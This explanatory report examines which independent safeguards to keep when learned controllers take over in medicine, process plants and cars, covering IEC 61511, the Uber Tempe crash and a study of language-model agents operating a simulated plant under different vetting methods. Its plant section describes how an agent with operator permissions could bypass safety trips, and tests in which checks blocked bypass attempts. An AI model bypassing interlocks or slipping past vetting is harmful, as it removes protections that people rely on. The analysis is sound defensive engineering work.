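The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts safe design first among the ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings and training. Court and colleagues cite FDA guidance for a similar ranking, in which changing the design works better than training or labels. The EU regulation also requires devices that deliver energy or substances to prevent, as far as possible, the accidental release of dangerous amounts. This requirement covers radiotherapy machines and insulin pumps, but the regulation does not say the protection must be independent of the controller. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a high-risk system robust, but does not require them.

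Technical standards can be stricter. The international standard for medical accelerators, IEC 60601-2-1, calls for two dose monitoring systems, so that the second can end the treatment if the first fails.

All of this applies to the product, but the clinic is responsible for the plan review, the weekly chart check and the measurement before treatment. A manufacturer can follow every rule when it updates an outlining model, and a clinic impressed by the new version can still drop the review that used to catch the model's mistakes.

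### What to keep

| Safeguard | Strength of the evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocks and dose monitors in the treatment machine | Strong that losing them can kill, but no measured catch rate | Accident investigations |
| Dose recalculation with separate beam data | Fairly strong for large errors | Physical audit with 18 failures |
| Plan reviews combined with checks during treatment | Moderate | Many incidents, judged on paper |
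| Slice-by-slice review of automated outlines | Weak | Known model failures and current practice |
| Standard margins as defaults, with a warning on changes | Weak | Failure of the alternatives in one small study |
| A fixed insulin cap outside the network | Untested | Engineering argument, with trials too small to detect rare overdoses |

The evidence here counts against only one check, the measurement before treatment, and only as a way of finding planning errors. A clinic with a well-separated recalculation could reasonably spend less of its physicists' time on that measurement, but it would still need a physical test of what the machine delivers. Measuring the dose behind the patient provides that test during treatment, and it was part of the most effective combination of checks that Ford and colleagues found.

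## Industrial plants: which protections should stay outside the learned controller?

A chemical company has less freedom to choose its safeguards than a hospital has to choose its checks on a treatment plan. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, limits what the safety system may share with the main controller, whatever technology that controller uses. Some companies already run learned controllers in working plants, and researchers have begun testing language models in the operator's role.

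### The layers around one reactor

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a plant that makes acetone by heating isopropyl alcohol in a reactor and separating the products in a distillation column. The reaction also releases hydrogen, so the pressure in the reactor rises if the gas can't escape fast enough. The plant is hypothetical, but it has the usual layers of protection. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar, and if it starts to climb, the layers act in this order:

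1. Process control: a control loop measures the pressure and opens a valve to vent more hydrogen.
2. Alarms: a warning tells the operator, who can reduce production, change a target or start a spare pump.
3. Safety instrumented system: at 4.00 bar it stops the heating and fully opens both the hydrogen vent and a separate blowdown valve. At 4.35 bar it also cuts the feed to 40 percent or less and stops the plant.
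4. Relief valve: it opens if the pressure still keeps rising.

HSE would call the automatic responses in step 3 "trips", but Vyas and Mercangöz call them "interlocks", as is common in the industry. A real site also has emergency plans for the plant and its neighbours in case all four layers fail.

### What IEC 61511 requires

The first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard (IEC, 2003) required the control system to be separate from the safety system and independent of it, but only as far as necessary to keep the safety system working properly. Ed Marszal, a longtime member of an American committee that works on the standard, explains on the Kenexis consultancy's podcast that the current edition keeps this qualification. A plant may therefore share some equipment between the two systems if the company can show that a control failure will not disable the protection.

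The standard also bars an analyst from claiming that a control system reduces a risk more than tenfold, unless the company builds the system to the requirements for safety systems. According to Kenexis, the current edition lets an analyst count the control system at most twice in one accident scenario.

A supplier may claim that its model predicts overfilling so well that a fuel tank no longer needs its float switch. With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, the switch made overflows 100 times rarer. The model would get credit for making them at most 10 times rarer, however good its test results were, and no credit when its own error caused the level to rise.

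Control and safety systems often share valves. The standard forbids this when a valve's failure would both create the danger and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The hydrogen vent in the simulated acetone plant is such a valve. The pressure loop uses it every minute, and the interlock has to open it fully at 4.00 bar. If the vent jams nearly shut, the pressure rises and the interlock can't open it, so the blowdown valve and the relief valve have to release the gas.

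Two further requirements in the standard protect features that an upgrade might remove. People must normally be able to operate the safety system's valves and switches by hand, for example with an emergency stop button, without going through its logic. Designers must also look for causes that could disable several layers at once. The standard's example is material that plugs both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors.

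Companies have combined control and safety to different degrees. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four designs:

- air-gapped: the systems have separate hardware, networks and engineering tools
- interfaced: a simple data link connects them
- integrated: they share a network and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program them
- common: both run in the same controller, possibly on the same processor

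In 2017 integrated designs were becoming more widespread, but designs of the "common" type were still rare. Manufacturers of combined systems use measures such as diverse hardware and separate processors to limit shared failures, and outside bodies certify the result. But The 61508 Association warns that the same people may end up programming and maintaining both systems, and that the risk of a cyber attack grows with integration.

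Separation also makes a learned controller easier to improve. Engineers change a control system far more often than a safety system. Marszal says that treating a combined system as a safety system generally makes a plant "unrunnable", because every new target would need formal approval as a change. Retraining a model changes far more than one target. If the trips are on separate hardware, the company can retrain the controller without proving again that the trips' logic is correct, although it still needs to check whether the trips catch the new version's errors.

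A data link can undo some of this separation. Marszal notes that control systems routinely send reset and bypass commands to safety systems. A bypass switches off part of the protection so that a technician can test or repair it, and an accidental bypass is a dangerous failure. An AI agent that logs in with an operator's permissions could therefore gain the ability to bypass a trip, even though nobody has changed the trip or its wiring. Before the switchover, engineers should list every command the new controller can send, including those it has no reason to use.

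### Language models in the operator's chair

Vyas and Mercangöz used language models to respond to faults in the acetone plant. The plant had eight control loops, 22 alarms, 11 interlocks and a spare for each of its five main pumps. Statistical software looked for unusual readings, another step ranked the likely faults, and a database supplied facts about the equipment. The language model then proposed up to three commands, such as setting a new temperature target or starting a spare pump. It could not move valves directly, change a trip threshold or bypass an interlock.

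The 20 scenarios were built from ten faults, including stopped pumps, a heater stuck on high, a leaking drum and a pressure sensor that read too low. Ten scenarios had one fault, seven had two and three had three. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

The researchers tried five ways of vetting the agent's proposals:

- No vetting: the plant carries out any command in a valid format and range.
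- Language-model judge: a second call to the same model decides whether the proposal is sensible.
- Simulation: a copy of the plant model runs 30 minutes ahead to show what the proposal would do.
- Fixed checks: software checks that the agent cites real plant data, identifies the hazard, has the authority to act and has followed the procedure.
- Fixed checks and simulation: a proposal must pass both the fixed checks and a 30-minute projection.

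After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal up to three times. The main comparison produced these numbers of plant stops:

| Model | No vetting | Judge | Simulation | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

No method was clearly best with the three stronger models. With Llama, the weakest model, the fixed checks cut the stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised them to 15. A judge built from the same model as the agent can make the same errors about the plant, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

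In at least four scenarios, Llama without the fixed checks did nothing, rather than something dangerous. When a single pump failed, it never started the spare without the checks, but with them it did so within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record the agent had to complete, and the feedback it received, may have guided it towards a usable command. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of blocking bad proposals.

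In a separate test, the fixed checks blocked 12 of 20 deliberately wrong proposals, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. The checks are a useful filter, but they would be a poor substitute for a safety system that ignores all bypass requests from the agent.

In another round, GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted. It had nine stops without vetting, 11 with the judge, five with either the simulation or the fixed checks alone, and six with both. Vetting may matter more when an agent has more opportunities to intervene, although the diagnosis and the feedback also changed between the two rounds.

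One failure in that round shows how an agent can put more demands on a safeguard. A drum was losing liquid through a leak, and the unvetted agent lowered its level target, so the control loop drained it faster. An interlock stopped the plant 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. In another scenario, the agent kept the plant running through a blocked hydrogen vent, but its repeated adjustments upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant stopped after the original fault had cleared.

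### What the interlocks were doing in the meantime

Vyas and Mercangöz count each plant stop as a loss, with an assumed cost of $20,000. In most of these stops, an interlock also worked as intended. The number of stops isn't an exact count of demands on the interlocks, because it includes a run that ended when the simulation itself failed and leaves out the five interlocks that can act without stopping the plant.

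With that caution, the agents seem to have reduced demands on the safety system from 18 stops to between five and eight in most arrangements. But even the best arrangements ended in a stop in a quarter of the scenarios. In the four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. More capable models might find a combination of actions that works, but shutting down is sometimes the right response.

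All 11 interlocks were active in every run, so the study provides no direct evidence about removing any of them. They were also unusually independent because they used the true state of the simulated plant. A faulty sensor could therefore mislead the control system without affecting the interlocks. Real interlocks rely on their own sensors, which can drift or become blocked.

Other limits make the differences between the vetting methods hard to interpret. Each combination of model, method and scenario ran only once, so a difference between five and seven stops could easily be due to chance. All four models were small, and much stronger ones are now available. The simulation used for vetting was a perfect copy of the plant, which no real company has.

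The simulation clock also stopped while the models generated their decisions. Mistral averaged 405 seconds per decision when the simulation vetted its proposals. In the fastest scenario, an interlock would stop the plant about seven minutes after the fault, so a decision that slow would leave almost no time to act. GPT-5 nano with the fixed checks took 28 seconds. An interlock that compares one reading with one number takes hardly any time, and it keeps this speed advantage even if the model's judgement is better.

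### Learned control in working plants

Companies have used learned controllers in real facilities for several years, and the best-known examples kept fixed limits around them. Google first used machine learning to recommend settings for cooling its data centres. In August 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that a system now controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met safety constraints.

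The cloud system checked each action against constraints that the data centre's operators had written. The local control system then checked it against its own constraints before carrying it out. The AI system discarded actions if its confidence in them was low, and Google restricted it to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. The older rules stayed in place, and operators could switch back to them at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent even with these restrictions.

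The Japanese automation company Yokogawa tested a learned controller at a chemical plant owned by JSR in early 2022. For 35 days, the controller adjusted distillation column valves that operators had set by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage them. The plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that the controller used about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

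Yokogawa's controller took over a manual task, and the company presented it as process control rather than as a replacement for the plant's safety system. The change could still remove a hidden safeguard, because someone who sets valves by hand has to keep looking at the column and may notice unrelated problems. The published savings don't show whether operators noticed fewer of these problems afterwards.

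These results on efficiency and stable operation come from companies with a stake in the technology. They are a good reason to let a learned system control a process within fixed limits, but they can't show what would happen without those limits.

General-purpose robot controllers appear less ready for industrial use. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 models against 149 criteria, such as safety and response time. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model helped with the scoring, and the researchers checked the scores against expert judgements.

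### Keeping the old controller as a fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their December 2025 guidance for owners of critical infrastructure such as power stations and waterworks. The agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions because these models are unreliable and tend to make up data. This warning is not a ban on learned control. The agencies describe predictive models as a typical tool close to the machinery and language models as more typical of business systems.

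The agencies advise owners to keep a way to return any process that uses AI to traditional automation or manual operation. They also advise setting thresholds for the return, such as when the AI performs too poorly, and leave the numbers to each owner. On the fuel tank, the old 90 percent rule could take over whenever the level passed 92 percent with the pump still running. The threshold should use a measurement that doesn't come from the model, because a wrong estimate from the model could prevent the handover.

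An owner who deletes the old program or scraps its hardware during an upgrade has no traditional automation to return to. The old controller also needs maintenance and regular tests, because a fallback that nobody has used for three years may no longer match the plant. If the fallback is manual, operators have to keep practising. The agencies suggest training operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they see and hear.

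A fallback is less independent than a trip because it may use the same gauge and valves as the learned controller, and a person or a system has to detect that it is needed. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, so they advise limiting such control unless a person is involved. A person may be too slow to respond to a fast hazard, so the safety instrumented system has to act first.

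The guidance also recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access. That works for a system that predicts when a generator will need repairs, because the AI can't disable a trip if it can't send anything back. A system that controls the plant has to send commands into the network, so its permissions matter much more.

### How standards classify the uses of AI

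The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into six levels by their connection to the safety function. The fuel tank examples are invented.

| Level | Where the AI is | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A camera model stops the pump in place of the float switch |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A model warns that the float switch may be sticking |
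| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the logic that stops the pump |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller keeps the tank fuller, so the float switch has to act more often |
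| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model predicts next month's fuel bill |

The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards. A simple linear formula whose numbers an engineer has chosen could qualify. Class II needs additional methods where those standards fall short, and for Class III no adequate methods were known in 2024. Deep-learning models probably belong to Class II or III.

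Keeping the float switch is therefore not always enough, because the report identifies no adequate methods for Class III technology even at Level C. The existing standards cover every class only at Level D. The owner of a tank with a Level C controller would need either a model that engineers can verify better or enough separation to stop the model from affecting the demands on the switch. That separation is hard to achieve when the model runs the pump.

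The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft in the autumn of 2026, so companies now installing learned safety functions must justify them largely without an agreed standard. BSI, the British standards body, believes this gap makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

### What European law demands

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, explicitly covers some learned safety functions. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", its manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in certifying it. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in. It is debatable whether a network frozen before sale counts as self-evolving.

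The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system never take a machine beyond its defined task and range of movement. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and to correct the machine at any time. A mechanical end stop is an easy way to prove that an arm cannot leave its permitted area, but the regulation does not require one.

Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a learned safety component is high-risk if the product it belongs to needs an independent assessment under laws such as the machinery law. Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are also high-risk. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, keep logs and enable people to oversee and stop the system.

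Under the Act, a component whose failure endangers people or property counts as a safety component, even if it has no protective function. A learned controller that only runs a process might therefore qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so companies need to check the current law for the dates.

Both laws require evidence about the learned component, but neither has a general rule that an older, independent safeguard must be kept alongside it. A company could therefore comply with both laws and still remove a relay that would have helped.

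### Hazards that no fixed rule can detect

A fixed trip needs a measurement and a limit to compare it with, and for some hazards neither is available in time. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) considers leaks that occur while a ship is taking on hydrogen fuel. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, and it becomes flammable when it makes up 4 percent of the air. Existing sensors show only how much is present now. A detailed physical simulation could predict where the gas will go, but it takes hours, and the crew may have only minutes.

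The system estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings, then forecasts how the cloud will spread, with a measure of uncertainty. Operators can use the forecast to act before the gas becomes flammable. An independent emergency shutdown still closes the valves at 4 percent, regardless of the forecast.

The tests used data from leaks in an open-ended channel because no public data existed for the relevant space inside a ship. The concentration forecasts were off by about 0.018 on average. If that is a fraction by volume, the error is almost half the lowest concentration at which the mixture is flammable. At that accuracy, the forecast could be a helpful early warning, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a shutdown.

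Flehmig and colleagues classify the forecast as Level D, meaning that it cannot affect the safety function. This seems too generous, because the forecast is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns and so changes the number of demands on the safety function, as a Level C system does. A forecast that is too low could also reassure operators who would otherwise have acted. The classification matters because only Level D allows the model to keep learning during operation. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same hydrogen readings in this design, so a sensor that reads too low could cause errors in both.

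Even so, the arrangement is sensible for a learned safety function. The model can trigger action earlier than the fixed rule would, but it can't prevent the fixed rule from acting. If the model misses a leak, the crew still have the protection they had before, provided the forecast hasn't made them less careful. However, the model can raise false alarms and, if it can stop the plant by itself, cause unnecessary shutdowns. Such shutdowns can be dangerous too, because stopping and restarting a plant exposes it to conditions that are rare in normal operation.

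The case for Level A1 is strongest where there is no fixed rule to keep. A robot that has to distinguish a person's arm from the part it should pick up has the same problem as a car whose laser sensor can't tell a pedestrian from a vehicle. A conventional trip would stop the robot for every part, while a learned detector could protect people without those stops.

Engineers often turn to machine learning because they lack an adequate model of the hazard, which also makes the result hard to verify. They can still reduce the harm that a missed detection would cause. A robot arm that moves more slowly and with less force may only bruise someone it hits. Guidelines for hydrogen-fuelled ships recommend putting the refuelling station on an open deck, where leaking gas can escape into the air even if nobody predicted the leak.

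## Road vehicles: what happens when automated driving displaces simpler safety systems?

The standard for process plants limits what a safety system may share with the controller it guards. In 2018, no American rule did the same for cars. Uber was then testing an automated driving system in Volvos that already had *automatic emergency braking* (AEB), which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Uber's system switched off Volvo's AEB whenever it took over the driving, and in March 2018 one of these cars killed a pedestrian.

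### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an automated test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. The road was dry and had street lights, but there was no crosswalk at that point. An Uber employee, whom the company called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

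Volvo had given Uber access to its safety software so that the emergency braking would turn off automatically. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an engineering study from the same investigation, gives two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake unit also had no way to prioritize between braking commands if both systems sent them.

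Uber's own system could brake, but only within limits. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what police later measured as possible on that road, or if the braking had to build up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. Uber called this "action suppression" and introduced it because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

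After that second, the system braked up to its limit only if that would prevent the crash completely. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
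| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects an unknown object and assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Predicts that a bicycle will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object is partly in the car's lane, so it plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle is in the car's path, and the one-second pause begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
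| 0.2 | 40 | Pause ends, alert sounds, gentle slowing planned | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The software's designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

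The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. On an earlier lap she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same street. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

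Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber dropped the position after a tablet made recording simple enough for one person. The NTSB points out that the second person could also have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties. The second person was therefore an unrecognized safeguard, and without one Uber relied even more on the driver's attention.

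Removing the one-second pause alone would probably have helped only slightly. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If the system had started braking then, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. With the limit Uber later adopted, which was four times higher, braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. These are rough calculations that assume the brakes respond instantly.

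### What Volvo's brakes might have done

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded. Since nobody knew exactly how the woman had moved, the company tried 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 simulations, the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

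Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The assumption about sensors matters most, because it was night and she was wearing a dark coat. In Uber's forward-camera recordings, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, half a second after the simulated warning. Later detection could still have left time to brake, but less. The 20 variations were guesses about one person's path, so 17 out of 20 is not a general success rate for emergency braking.

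The result is physically plausible. At 44 mph, braking as hard as the road allowed, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 26 metres away 1.4 seconds before impact. However, its speed was at the edge of the system's range, because Volvo's pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph. According to Volvo's specification, the system could also reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph before hitting a pedestrian. That would leave about 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with simulated impacts below 10 mph.

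Independent tests on real cars provide some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph. The evidence that Volvo's system would have made the crash less severe is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would have prevented it.

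### The two obstacles Uber later removed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with Volvo's warning and braking left on. Its engineers had resolved the incompatibility between the two systems by moving their radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command braking.

Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed the system to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It put a second person back in the car and limited tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but only at those speeds. At 45 mph, a car has to react to objects much farther away, where its sensor data is less certain.

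In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision. This suggests that Uber had corrected this particular error, whereas Volvo's simulation concerns protection that doesn't require anyone to know about the error beforehand.

The priority rules introduced a new point of failure because which system took priority depended on the circumstances. A rule that sometimes favours the driving software could let it block the emergency brake. Always applying the stronger of the two systems' braking commands would avoid this, but the car would then brake for false alarms from either system.

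### A separate brake that may also have learned

In the Tempe crash, automated driving had displaced a Volvo safety system that probably also used machine learning. Volvo's system combined radar with a camera and had to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, a task for which carmakers generally use classifiers trained on images. The NTSB doesn't describe Volvo's method, but a fixed rule is unlikely to have recognised a person in a camera image.

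The system was valuable because it was separate from Uber's. It had its own radar and camera, used software from a different company, and did a narrower job. It only had to predict whether something close was about to be in the way, not where a bicycle would go over the next several seconds. Its sensors had a shorter range than Uber's, but it might have prevented the crash because it was unlikely to make the same mistake about the pedestrian's path.

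Volvo's system wasn't fully independent of Uber's. Both acted through the same brakes, and a dark coat or a person partly hidden by a bicycle could confuse both cameras. The most serious connection was the command that turned Volvo's system off at the moment Uber's took over. Uber said everything required by federal safety standards had stayed on. As with keyless ignition, a car could still meet the standards after losing a protection they didn't cover.

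The same question arises with driving systems that owners install themselves, such as comma.ai's openpilot, which takes over some of the steering and speed control in ordinary cars. For some car models, openpilot's settings include a warning that letting it control the speed will disable the factory emergency braking. In September 2026, American regulators opened an investigation after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). It is not yet clear whether any of those cars had its factory emergency braking disabled.

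### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

Researchers can measure how much emergency braking helps human drivers by comparing the crash records of cars with and without it. Two of the main American sources are the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the government pool their data. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS published estimates for rear-end crashes, and in 2022 she published estimates for pedestrian crashes. PARTS published its figures in 2025.

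| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 50% | IIHS |
| The same, 2015 to 2017 models | 46% | PARTS |
| The same, 2021 to 2023 models | 52% | PARTS |
| Hitting a pedestrian, all conditions | 27% | IIHS |
| Hitting a pedestrian in daylight | 32% | IIHS |
| Hitting a pedestrian in the dark, with street lights | 33% | IIHS |
| Hitting a pedestrian in the dark, without street lights | No measurable effect | IIHS |
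| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 9% | PARTS |

The two sources agree closely on rear-end crashes. They differ much more on pedestrian crashes, partly because they cover different cars and define the crashes differently, so the true benefit for pedestrians is uncertain. The failure on unlit roads is serious because many pedestrians die in the dark. The Tempe crash happened on a road with street lights, where the IIHS did find a benefit.

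Emergency braking roughly halves one kind of crash, so it is a weak safeguard compared with the float switch on the fuel tank, which made overflows 100 times rarer. Halving those crashes is still a large benefit when the car already has the equipment, and few other vehicle safeguards have as much evidence from real use.

These figures don't transfer directly to a self-driving car because they describe crashes caused by human drivers, who often look away or follow too closely. A learned controller makes different errors, so a developer who wants to know what factory braking adds would have to test it in situations that the developer's own software handles badly.

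### An American rule that may arrive two years late

In 2024 the US road safety agency NHTSA issued a standard that would require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. These vehicles would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate* reported. NHTSA made these forecasts before the rule took effect, so they are weaker evidence than the crash records.

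*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) explains that later amendments, a lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts the change.

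Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's objection that the government is meanwhile speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The braking systems differ because many driverless cars carry far more sensors than most cars on sale, which have only one forward camera and perhaps a radar. Still, the test results are a reason not to count on factory braking as a backup at night.

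Almost all new American cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the standard mainly affects how well the braking must work. The proposal would also add procedures to check that a system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. The failure of the switch at Buncefield also went undetected.

A binding standard could also change the choice that Uber faced. If the law requires cars to brake for pedestrians, a company that installs its own driving system would find it harder to justify switching that function off without providing an equivalent.

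### Cameras without radar

Tesla removed sensors rather than switching off a separate system. In May 2021 it announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars would no longer have a forward radar, and in 2022 it began removing the ultrasonic sensors that measure distances of a few metres during parking. Its driving software now relies on cameras to detect what is around the car.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in April 2021 that sensors can contradict each other, writing, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" The company later developed a more precise radar and installed it in some cars, but concluded that it added more noise than useful information, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). This Chinese article is AI-generated and is a weak source for the company's reasoning.

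The argument has some merit for the older radars. They had trouble telling apart objects that were close together, and carmakers often programmed them to ignore stationary objects so that the car wouldn't brake for signs and bridges. After Tesla removed the radar, IIHS tested the camera-only Model 3 and gave it its top safety award again, but those tests didn't use fog or low sun. Removing the radar also didn't end false braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

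Critics note that Musk reportedly overruled Tesla engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He later acknowledged privately that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no good enough radar was available. These claims come from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the American site Electrek.

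新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes the US federal investigation into crashes that happened in poor visibility while Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software was on. The software still requires a driver to supervise it. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. By July 2026 it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million cars. Sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras in the crashes. The investigation had reached the engineering analysis stage, after which NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

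On 2 July the agency demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", including messages and test data. Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. The title suggests that radar prevented crashes, but it isn't evidence of whether it did or how often. In early December 试驾备忘录 still described the dispute as unresolved.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are also too few to show that radar would have helped. The investigators would need to compare crash rates in fog and glare for similar cars with and without radar, running the same software. Even that comparison would be difficult if the software ignored the radar in older cars.

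The investigation also covers a change to the alert that tells the driver when poor camera visibility has reduced the software's performance. In 2024 Tesla changed this alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The car has no second type of sensor to rely on in fog, so it depends more on the driver taking over, and weakening the alert affects this main remaining protection. A software update in November 2026 adjusted how the car controls its speed in bad weather, which could give the cameras and the driver more time.

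Whether a radar is an independent safeguard depends on how the car uses it. If the radar only feeds the driving software, it can't stop the car when the software is wrong, although it still provides information in fog. It could stop the car if it were able to trigger the brakes through separate logic. That arrangement also makes it easier to answer Musk's question about which sensor to believe when they disagree, because either one can stop the car. Engineers then have to decide how many false stops they will accept.

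### What driverless cars keep

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat, so its backups have to handle failures that a person would otherwise handle. Waymo, the company that runs the largest American fleet, lists several in the 2021 edition of its safety report:

- a second computer that runs all the time and brings the car to a stop if the main one fails
- a second braking system
- a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply
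- backup power for the critical driving systems
- separate collision-avoidance systems that watch the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't respond to an object

The last of these does a similar job to the system Uber had switched off, while the others deal with a different problem. A second computer would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Uber's computer was working as designed and its sensors reported no faults. A second set of brakes would not have helped either, because nothing had commanded the first set to brake hard.

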